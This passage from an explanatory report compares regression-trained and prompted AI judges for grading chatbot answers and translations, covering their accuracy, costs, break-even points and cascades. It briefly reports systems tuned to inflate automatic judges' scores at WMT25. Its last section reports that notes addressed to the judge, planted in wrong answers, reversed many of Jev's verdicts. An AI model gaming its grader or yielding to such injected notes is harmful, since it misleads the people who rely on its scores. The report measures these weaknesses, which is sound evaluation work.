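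The small judges also did badly on LLMBar's four sets of deceptive pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 17% to 47%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing and 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

These judges accept written instructions, but changing the instructions had little effect. Auto-J classified 59.6% of answers correctly with its original, general instructions and 58.3% when Huang and colleagues asked it specifically about factual errors. GPT-4 classified 72.5% correctly.

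They then trained three judges on the same data: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its scores as text, the same model with a newly added head, and a much smaller DeBERTa encoder. On Prometheus's test set, the three judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. The training data determined the scores far more than the model's size or output method did. Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge is a task-specific classifier, even if it writes text.

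All of these models are now old, and most of the small judges were trained on labels from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The study is therefore better evidence about narrow training than about regression on human scores.

### Newer chatbots and new questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate trained judges are on answers from newer models. Their main test used difficult mathematics problems. A group of mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of them, and a stronger, mostly newer group solved 42% to 50%. Each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

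Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. This could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing judges on the same new answers gives better evidence. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers always beat judges trained on the weaker models' answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. They were also about as good at judging the weaker models' answers, so updating the training data did little harm.

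Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not trained on than on new answers to their training questions. These judges choose between answers, but regression judges, which predict scores, face the same risk.

### Translations written for an audience

A translation that suits a text message between friends may be bad for a business letter. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had models translate 504 English sentences into each of five languages, with and without an instruction about the audience and tone. Without the instruction, one model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with the formal *vous*. When told that the sentence was a sarcastic message between friends, it used *tu* and a lighter tone.

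Two judges scored the translations. XCOMET-XL, a regression judge, compared each translation with the source and a reference. Gemini 3 Flash, a prompted model, read the audience instruction but no reference. It gave one score from 0 to 100 for preserving the meaning and another for suiting the audience. The table shows how scores changed when Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 received the instruction.

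| Language | XCOMET-XL | Gemini, meaning | Gemini, audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.014 | +2.4 | +9.3 |
| Indonesian | −0.028 | +4.7 | +15.1 |
| Ukrainian | −0.027 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Khmer | −0.041 | +1.2 | +7.9 |
| Javanese | −0.049 | +0.2 | +7.1 |

In 21% to 50% of cases from conversations and social media, Gemini preferred the translation made with the instruction while XCOMET preferred the other one. In more formal material, such as how-to guides, this happened in about 10% of cases. Merx and colleagues suggest that some of XCOMET's preference may come from the reference translations, which were rather formal.

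There is some evidence that the instructions did improve the translations. In a separate test where the right grammatical gender depended on the previous sentence, an instruction raised Gemma's accuracy from 47.0% to 72.9%. This test measured accuracy against existing annotations, without an AI judge.

Gemini's advantage came largely from the instruction. When Merx and colleagues hid it from Gemini, the change in its meaning score fell from +2.4 to −2.3 for French and from +1.2 to −3.4 for Khmer. Like XCOMET, Gemini then treated the adaptations as errors. A regression judge could also take the audience as an input, but it would need to be trained on human scores for translations aimed at different audiences.

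The study also shows that a prompted judge can apply a new criterion unevenly across languages. One native speaker per language scored 160 translations. Gemini's audience scores correlated with the speaker's at 0.82 for French but only 0.54 for Khmer and 0.57 for Ukrainian. Even these correlations may overstate how well Gemini applied the criterion. The speakers' own scores for meaning and audience correlated at 0.86, so a judge could do fairly well on audience by measuring only meaning.

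### Output in the wrong language

The clearest silent failure in the study involved a 4-billion-parameter Gemma translating into Javanese. With the instruction, 45.5% of its outputs failed completely, compared with 7.0% without it, mostly because they were in another language such as Indonesian. Gemini's average meaning score fell from 43 to 25, but XCOMET's score rose from 0.625 to 0.707. XCOMET probably did not detect the wrong language.

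Prompted judges can also miss this kind of failure. At the 2025 WMT contest, some systems wrote Serbian in the wrong script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well judges could detect disastrous translations, meaning those a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, 49% for MetricX-25 and 42% for COMET-22. But GEMBA-v2, which prompts the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reached only 29%. A prompt that names the required language and script might help, and a simple language detector could catch many of these failures before any judge scores them.

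### Tasks left out of training

A small trained judge can handle unfamiliar material when its task stays the same. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained the encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* to check answers against a reference, using seven sets of questions, and also tested it on eight others. The table averages their results within each group and includes two prompted models for comparison, because the new sets may be harder or easier than those used in training.

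| Questions | Encoder, 210 million parameters | Gemma-3, 12 billion | Qwen-3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, in the encoder's training | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Multiple choice, left out | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| About a passage, in the encoder's training | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| About a passage, left out | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Mathematics, in the encoder's training | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics, left out | 92% | 93% | 94% |

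On multiple choice and mathematics, the encoder's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on the new sets, but the prompted models' accuracy also fell by 2 to 3 points, so most of the encoder's drop comes from harder questions. For questions about a passage, the encoder led Gemma by about 5 points on familiar sets and trailed it by about 3 on new ones. Part of its lead on the familiar sets may have come from learning how the labelling model treated them. This explanation is tentative because each group had only two sets.

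The encoder also performed well on answers from models left out of training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues excluded models from four families and compared the result with training on all of them. Across 12 models and three types of question, the largest loss was 3 points and most were below 1.

A change of answer format reduced accuracy more. An encoder trained on answers ending in a fixed phrase correctly judged 84.3% of free-form answers about a passage, while one trained on free-form answers correctly judged 91.6%. In mathematics the gap was only 0.4 points. A company that expects answers in varied formats should therefore include those formats in its training data.

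These results are much better than those of the 2024 judges, probably because matching a reference means the same thing in every subject. What makes an answer helpful varies more between subjects, so the encoder's success is weak evidence that a small judge trained to score helpfulness on recipes could do the same for medicine.

### Choosing the texts a judge likes

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to every question and shows the user the one the judge scores highest. The judge will tend to overrate that answer, because an answer can win by being good or by benefiting from one of the judge's errors.

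Let the judge's score be $m = q + e$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e$ is an unrelated error. If both follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, picking the best of $n$ answers raises the average score and the average quality by

$$\Delta m = c_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \Delta q = c_n\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

The constant $c_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $n$ draws exceeds the mean, on average, and is about 1.77 for $n = 16$. If both standard deviations are 5 points on a 100-point scale, choosing the best of 16 raises the score by 12.5 points but quality by only 6.2. In general, the share of the score gain that reflects better quality equals the squared correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

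This can make the judge pick the wrong winner. Suppose X's answers are worth 60 points on average before selection, and chatbot Y, which writes one answer per question, averages 68. After selection, X's answers are worth 66.2, but the judge gives them 72.5. Y is still better, yet the judge puts X ahead by 4.5 points.

An ideal squared-error judge would avoid this on familiar texts, because the answers it scores at 70 are worth 70 on average, even if the company picks them for their high scores. Real judges still make errors because their training data is limited. A system that trains on a judge's scores can also learn to write texts unlike any in the judge's training set, and the judge's errors may be larger on those texts.

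Evaluating with a second judge helps only if its errors are different. If its errors are the same size as the first judge's and correlate with them at 0.5, it gives X 69.4 and still picks the wrong winner. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found this problem in translation when developers used judges to filter training data or choose translations. Using judges this way distorted the scores for individual translations, even scores from related judges that the developers had not used.

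### Tuned systems at WMT25

Some translation systems at the 2025 WMT contest had been tuned to score well with automated judges. To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues recalculated soft pairwise accuracy using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Judge | Type | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
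|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Regression | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | Regression | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Control that reads only the translation | Regression | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | Formula | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Removing the other systems halved GPT-4.1's lead over COMET-22, from 0.140 to 0.070, and cut its lead over MetricX-25 from 0.138 to 0.084. Tuning could therefore explain much, but not all, of the regression judges' poor system-level result. The results for chrF and the prompted judges barely changed, but they should have improved too if the smaller group was easier to rank for some other reason.

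Any judge that makes errors can overrate texts optimised for it, so the result does not show a flaw specific to regression. Developers had good reason to tune against regression judges, which return finely graded scores and, in COMET's case, are free to download. They are starting to tune against prompted judges too. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) report in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some teams trained their systems on scores from GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge also used in the contest's automatic ranking. They warn that prompted judges may also give such systems inflated scores.

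Regression judges do seem to have one extra weakness, which is that tuning a system against one can also raise its score on another. The control judge improved most in the table, although nobody had an obvious reason to tune a system against a judge that ignores the source. It and COMET-22 both learned from human scores collected at earlier WMT contests and use the same kind of backbone, so they probably share many errors. Prompted judges built on different models may share fewer errors, but the table can't show this because it doesn't identify systems tuned against a prompted judge.

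### Checks once a judge is in use

The most useful check is to keep collecting new human scores. Each month, the company could have people grade a random sample of recent answers and compare their scores with the judge's. The sample has to be random because a judge's confidence only partly predicts its errors. Huang and colleagues evaluated JudgeLM on a safety test it had not been trained on. It was right 95% of the time on the half of cases where its output probabilities were most concentrated, compared with 83% on a random half.

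The company should calculate the judge's average error separately for each chatbot, subject, language and answer format. A judge that overrates one chatbot by 0.4 points and underrates another by 0.4 can have an average error of zero across the two. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 50 graded answers per chatbot give a standard error of 0.14, so an average error of 0.4 would be nearly three times the standard error.

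Disagreement between different kinds of judges can show which results to check first. For English to Egyptian Arabic, all three regression judges in the ranking by Kocmi and colleagues scored the 7-billion-parameter Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both prompted judges scored Gemini higher. This could be because the system was tuned for the regression judges, or because judges have difficulty telling Egyptian Arabic from the standard language. Only people who know the dialect can decide which system is better, and the contest's human ranking replaced the automatic one for the systems that people scored.

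Developers who use a judge to select outputs or train a model should not also use it in the final evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one regression judge only to select translations and evaluated them with five other metrics. Two of these, MetricX and XCOMET, may share errors with the selecting judge, so the study's human evaluation of English-to-Japanese translations was an important additional check.

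When the new human scores reveal a lasting error, the company can retrain its regression judge, or revise a prompted judge's instructions and refit its correction. Retraining can start from the existing judge. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on older answers and continued their training on newer ones. Two of the three then came close to the performance of judges trained only on newer answers when scoring newer answers, and two of the three did better than those judges when scoring older answers. The new training set should include texts that the old judge overrated, with their human scores, because they show which features the old judge wrongly rewarded.

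## What each judge costs

A regression judge costs more to set up than a prompted judge but less per grade. Which one costs less overall depends mostly on how many grades the company needs before it has to change the judge.

### The full account

| Cost | Regression judge | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores for training | Often thousands | None, or a few hundred for calibration |
| Setup | Computer time for training | Writing and testing prompts |
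| Each grade | Running a small model | The provider's charge for tokens |
| Human scores for validation | Needed | Needed, in the same number |
| Upkeep | Regular human checks and a computer to run the model | Regular human checks and new tests when the model changes |
| A new rubric | New human scores, retraining and validation | A new prompt and validation |

Human scores are usually the largest cost. For POLLUX, Martynov and colleagues paid $262,316 for 467,751 expert scores, or $0.56 for one expert's score on one criterion. The experts earned $10.73 an hour for writing the test requests, and at that wage $0.56 buys about three minutes of work. Having three experts score each text would cost $1.68 per text for each criterion. A team that discards half its ratings, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, pays twice as much for each rating it keeps.

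Writing requests for the models to answer can also cost money. POLLUX's experts took an average of two hours or more to write each one, so the 2,100 requests cost at least $45,000 in wages. A company that grades answers to its own users' questions avoids this expense.

Both judges need human scores for validation, so the regression judge's only extra human-scoring cost is for its training data. Calibration can reduce the total cost of either judge. Landesberg (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated cheap scores with high-quality labels for 5% of texts and reached 99% accuracy in ranking systems at 14 times lower cost.

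Regular human checks can cost more than the original training scores. If people grade 50 answers from each of six chatbots on three criteria every month, the company buys 900 scores. At POLLUX's price, these cost $504, or about $6,000 over a year, whichever judge the company uses. The regression judge can later be trained on these scores, so some of the money also pays for its next update.

A prompted judge has an upkeep cost when its provider replaces the model, because the new model may score the same answers differently, as Yang, Hou and Yang note in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). OpenAI lets customers stay on a dated version of a model, which postpones the problem until OpenAI withdraws that version. The customer can then test the replacement on answers that people have already graded, which means paying the new model's fees but collecting few new human scores.

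### The price of one grade

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the prompt and the text) and output tokens (the reply, including any hidden reasoning). Garland and Berger's entry in the 2026 WMT contest used 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page, $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this would cost about $331. Output was only 14% of the tokens but would be nearly half the cost, even though the prompt asked for scores without reasons. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page, the same number of tokens would cost about $99.

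Garland and Berger saved tokens by sending up to 20 passages in one call, so they didn't have to repeat the instructions for each passage. Caching also reduces the cost of repeated instructions, because OpenAI charges only $0.25 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored. With a 2,000-token rubric and a 300-token answer, caching the rubric cuts the input cost from $0.00575 to $0.00125 per call.

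A GPT-5.4 call with 1,000 input tokens and 170 output tokens costs about $0.005. If the reply is just a number, it costs about $0.0026, so a short explanation nearly doubles the cost of a grade.

Small models are much cheaper to run. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained BERT-as-a-Judge, the encoder that checks answers against a reference, in about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $50 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. The encoder needs about 200 milliseconds per answer on an Apple M1, a laptop processor, so one laptop could grade 100,000 answers in under six hours. A regression judge of the same size would take about as long per text.

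A small judge that grades 18,000 answers an hour on a computer that costs $1.80 an hour costs $0.0001 per grade, assuming the computer is always busy. If the computer runs all day for only 10,000 grades, each one costs $0.0043, almost as much as a grade from a prompted large model. A company with few texts can avoid this by saving them up and running the judge once a day.

### The break-even point

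Let $F$ be the cost of the extra human scores plus training, $s$ the small model's price per grade and $p$ the prompted model's. After $N$ grades, the regression judge has cost $F + sN$ and the prompted judge $pN$. The two are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{F}{p-s} = \frac{\text{extra label cost} + \text{training cost}}{\text{prompted price per grade} - \text{small-model price per grade}}.$$

The prompted judge is cheaper for fewer grades than this, and the regression judge is cheaper for more.

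As an illustration, take 5,000 extra human scores at $0.56 each, $50 of training, and prices of $0.005 for a prompted grade and $0.0001 for a small-model grade:

$$N^* = \frac{5{,}000 \times 0.56 + 50}{0.005 - 0.0001} = \frac{2{,}850}{0.0049} \approx 582{,}000$$

If each text needs five grades from separate calls, the break-even point is about 116,000 texts. Asking for all five grades in one call lowers the cost, but not to a fifth, because the model still has to produce five verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with three prompted judges on texts averaging nearly five criteria each, and using one call per text cut the cost by 18% to 45%. With a 45% cut, the illustrative break-even point would rise to about 215,000 texts.

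The company in the running example still has 97,000 answers to grade on three criteria, or 291,000 grades. At the illustrative prices, a prompted judge would cost $1,455, while training and running a regression judge would cost $79. Buying training scores for 2,000 answers would add $3,360, making the regression judge more than twice as expensive as the prompted one. If the company has already paid for those scores, the regression judge breaks even with the prompted one after about 10,000 grades.

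Testing prompts can also be expensive. The search by Salinas and colleagues cost about $2,000. Adding that to the prompted judge's cost would lower the illustrative break-even point to about 173,000 grades. But a search can find a cheaper model that grades well enough, which would raise the break-even point.

The training scores could come from a large model instead of people. At $0.005 each, 5,000 scores would cost $25, and the regression judge would break even after about 15,000 grades. But the company would still need human scores to measure the errors the judge copied from the large model.

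### Cheaper models and changing rubrics

The price of the prompted model can move the break-even point by a factor of 40. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the fees of 13 hosted judges on the same 120 judgments. The prompted judges returned a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. The table combines some of these fees with the illustrative set-up cost of $2,850 and small-model price of $0.0001. RewardBench here mixes chat, safety and reasoning questions, and JudgeBench is harder.

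| Prompted judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Break-even grades | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 236,000 | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 476,000 | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | $4.81 | 605,000 | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 7.0 million | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 9.8 million | 89.1% | 64.0% |

On RewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash came within half a point of GPT-6 at about 4% of the fee. A regression judge would have to produce millions of grades before it saved money compared with Gemini 3 Flash. On JudgeBench, the cheap models were much less accurate, so a company whose texts resemble JudgeBench's would have to compare the regression judge with an expensive model.

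Rubric changes add to the regression judge's cost. Suppose the company revises its rubric four times, and each revision requires 1,000 new human scores and $50 of retraining. The four revisions add $2,440, which raises the illustrative break-even point to about 1.08 million grades. If none of the old scores can be reused and each revision needs 5,000 new ones, the break-even point rises to 2.9 million.

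At 50,000 grades a month, the regression judge in the illustration takes nearly a year to recover its original cost. A company that replaces the whole rubric every six months would never recover that cost. A small change to the rubric, such as a new rule for polite refusals, may require new scores only for the refusals.

### How cascades work

A company can also combine two judges in a *cascade*. A cheap judge grades every text, and the software keeps its grade if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, a stronger judge grades the text again and its grade replaces the first one. The expected cost per text is

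$$\mathbb{E}[c] = c_1 + e\,c_2,$$

where $c_1$ is the cheap judge's price, $c_2$ is the stronger judge's average price on the texts it receives, and $e$ is the share of texts passed on. The accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)\,A_1 + e\,A_2,$$

where $A_1$ is the cheap judge's accuracy on the texts it keeps and $A_2$ is the stronger judge's accuracy on the rest. A cascade can therefore beat the stronger judge only if the cheap judge is more accurate on the texts it keeps.

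With the illustrative prices, using a small judge that passes 20% of texts to the prompted judge lowers the cost per grade from $0.005 to $0.0011. But the company still has to pay to train the small judge, and it saves nothing on those 20% of texts, so the break-even point rises from 582,000 to about 731,000 grades. If the small judge has to score every text ten times to estimate its own uncertainty, as in the dropout method, the break-even point is 950,000 grades.

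The stronger judge can also be a person. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes an automated judge that checked 9,081 pairs of shop listings for matching products. The judge cost $0.32 and left 2,686 uncertain pairs for people. Checking those at $0.56 per pair would cost about $1,500, so nearly all the expense would come from the 30% of pairs the judge didn't settle. Paddo read 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 48, but that sample is too small to show how reliable the judge's confidence is.

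### What kind of model Jev is

The judge in paddo's test was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev is a *decision model*, which reads text and instructions but returns only probabilities or scores. It answers three types of question: whether a statement is true, which of several options is right, and where a text falls on a described scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

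Jev returns numbers without writing text, like a regression judge, but the user describes the criterion in words and supplies no human scores, as with a prompted judge. Almeida (2026) says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that TypeSafe used a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The company hasn't disclosed the model's size or training data, so Jev's results are not evidence about small models trained by regression on human scores.

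More is known about Perplexity's Decider, an open model of the same type. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that Perplexity built it on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, using about 626,000 training examples. Some examples came with human scores from HelpSteer2, and others had labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) ran 346,009 requests to Jev for under $10, or less than $0.00003 each. A small regression judge at the illustrative price of $0.0001 per request would never break even against Jev, so it would be worth training only if it were more accurate.

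### The September 2026 Jev study

Li and colleagues compared Jev with 16 other judges, mainly GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, 0.36% of what GPT-6 cost. Its median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6.

| Task | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Checking an answer against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
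| Checking a final answer against a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Choosing the correct answer to a hard question (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |

Jev stayed within three points of GPT-6 when the text alone was enough to decide the verdict. It trailed by more when a judge had to work something out, with gaps of 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Elaborate writing also misled Jev more, and it trailed GPT-6 by 13.5 points when the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

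Jev's confidence was usually low when it was wrong, which makes it suitable for a cascade. On 4,850 judgments, Li and colleagues kept Jev's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and used GPT-6's verdict for the other 23%. Jev was right on 94.7% of the judgments where its verdict was kept, and GPT-6 was right on 75.0% of the rest, which were harder. The cascade's overall accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone.

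The cascade cost 33% as much as using GPT-6 for every judgment, although it sent only 23% of the judgments to GPT-6. Jev was unsure more often on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 cost more per judgment. A company that estimates a cascade's cost from the stronger judge's average price can therefore budget too little.

For a stricter test, the team fixed the threshold in advance and used 1,610 new pairs of answers. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the fee. On the RewardBench pairs, which made up most of the set, it was 1.3 points more accurate at 27% of the fee. On the JudgeBench pairs, it was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 (92.2% against 93.0%) at 67% of the fee.

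Comparing costs with GPT-6 overstates the savings, because GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the 4,850 judgments at half the price. A cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 was 91.2% accurate, against 91.1% for GPT-5.6 alone. The cascade cost 17% as much as GPT-6, but about a third as much as GPT-5.6 alone.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another, so the company has to choose it using its own labelled examples. For each example, Li and colleagues recorded whether the cascade did better than the stronger judge ($d_i = 1$), the same ($0$) or worse ($-1$). They chose the lowest threshold that satisfied

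$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \geq -0.02,$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of these values, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of examples. The rule allows a loss of two percentage points and leaves a margin for chance. If no threshold satisfies it, the stronger judge grades everything.

The margin matters with small samples. On 100 pairs from one set, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the true loss could plausibly have been 4.3, so the rule gave 0.95. In simulations, choosing by the average alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. With the margin and about 100 labels, this fell to about 5%. At POLLUX's price, 100 labels cost $56.

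Li and colleagues then ran the whole procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets of difficult questions. Jev alone got 76.1% right, while the cascade and GPT-6 both got 90.2%. The cascade sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and still cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6 alone.

### When a cascade saves little

A stronger judge can't correct errors that it shares with a cheaper one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested for shared errors on 5,003 grades for individual criteria, a task closer to the company's than choosing between two answers. Jev cost $0.063 for the whole set, and three lower-priced prompted judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. For Jev's most confident errors on scaled criteria, the prompted judges gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

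These cascades therefore saved money but added little accuracy. A cascade that ran Jev first and matched the best prompted judge cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of nine datasets. When the prompted judges graded all criteria in one call, which made them cheaper, this was true on only four datasets.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested a newer Jev and 13 other decision models. On LLMBar, a cascade that sent 17% of pairs to Claude Opus 5.5 matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, cascades sent 41% to 60% of pairs to Opus and were still 2 to 3 points less accurate than Opus alone. Some cheap judges were also easy to manipulate. Adding a note addressed to the judge to the wrong answer reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts, compared with at most 2.3% for the four main prompted judges. The rate for the other decision models ranged from 0% to 49%.

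Subramanian also paid for the large model's reasoning only once per question, by having GPT-5.6 write a reference answer and Jev compare 16 answers with it. This cost $0.0051 per question, compared with $0.0827 when GPT-5.6 reasoned about all 16 answers itself. On questions with a single correct answer, Jev's top-ranked answer was right 90.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6's was right 91.2% of the time. The saving depends on having many answers to the same question, because GPT-5.6 could grade a single answer directly for about $0.0052, roughly the cost of the reference answer and all 16 of Jev's grades.
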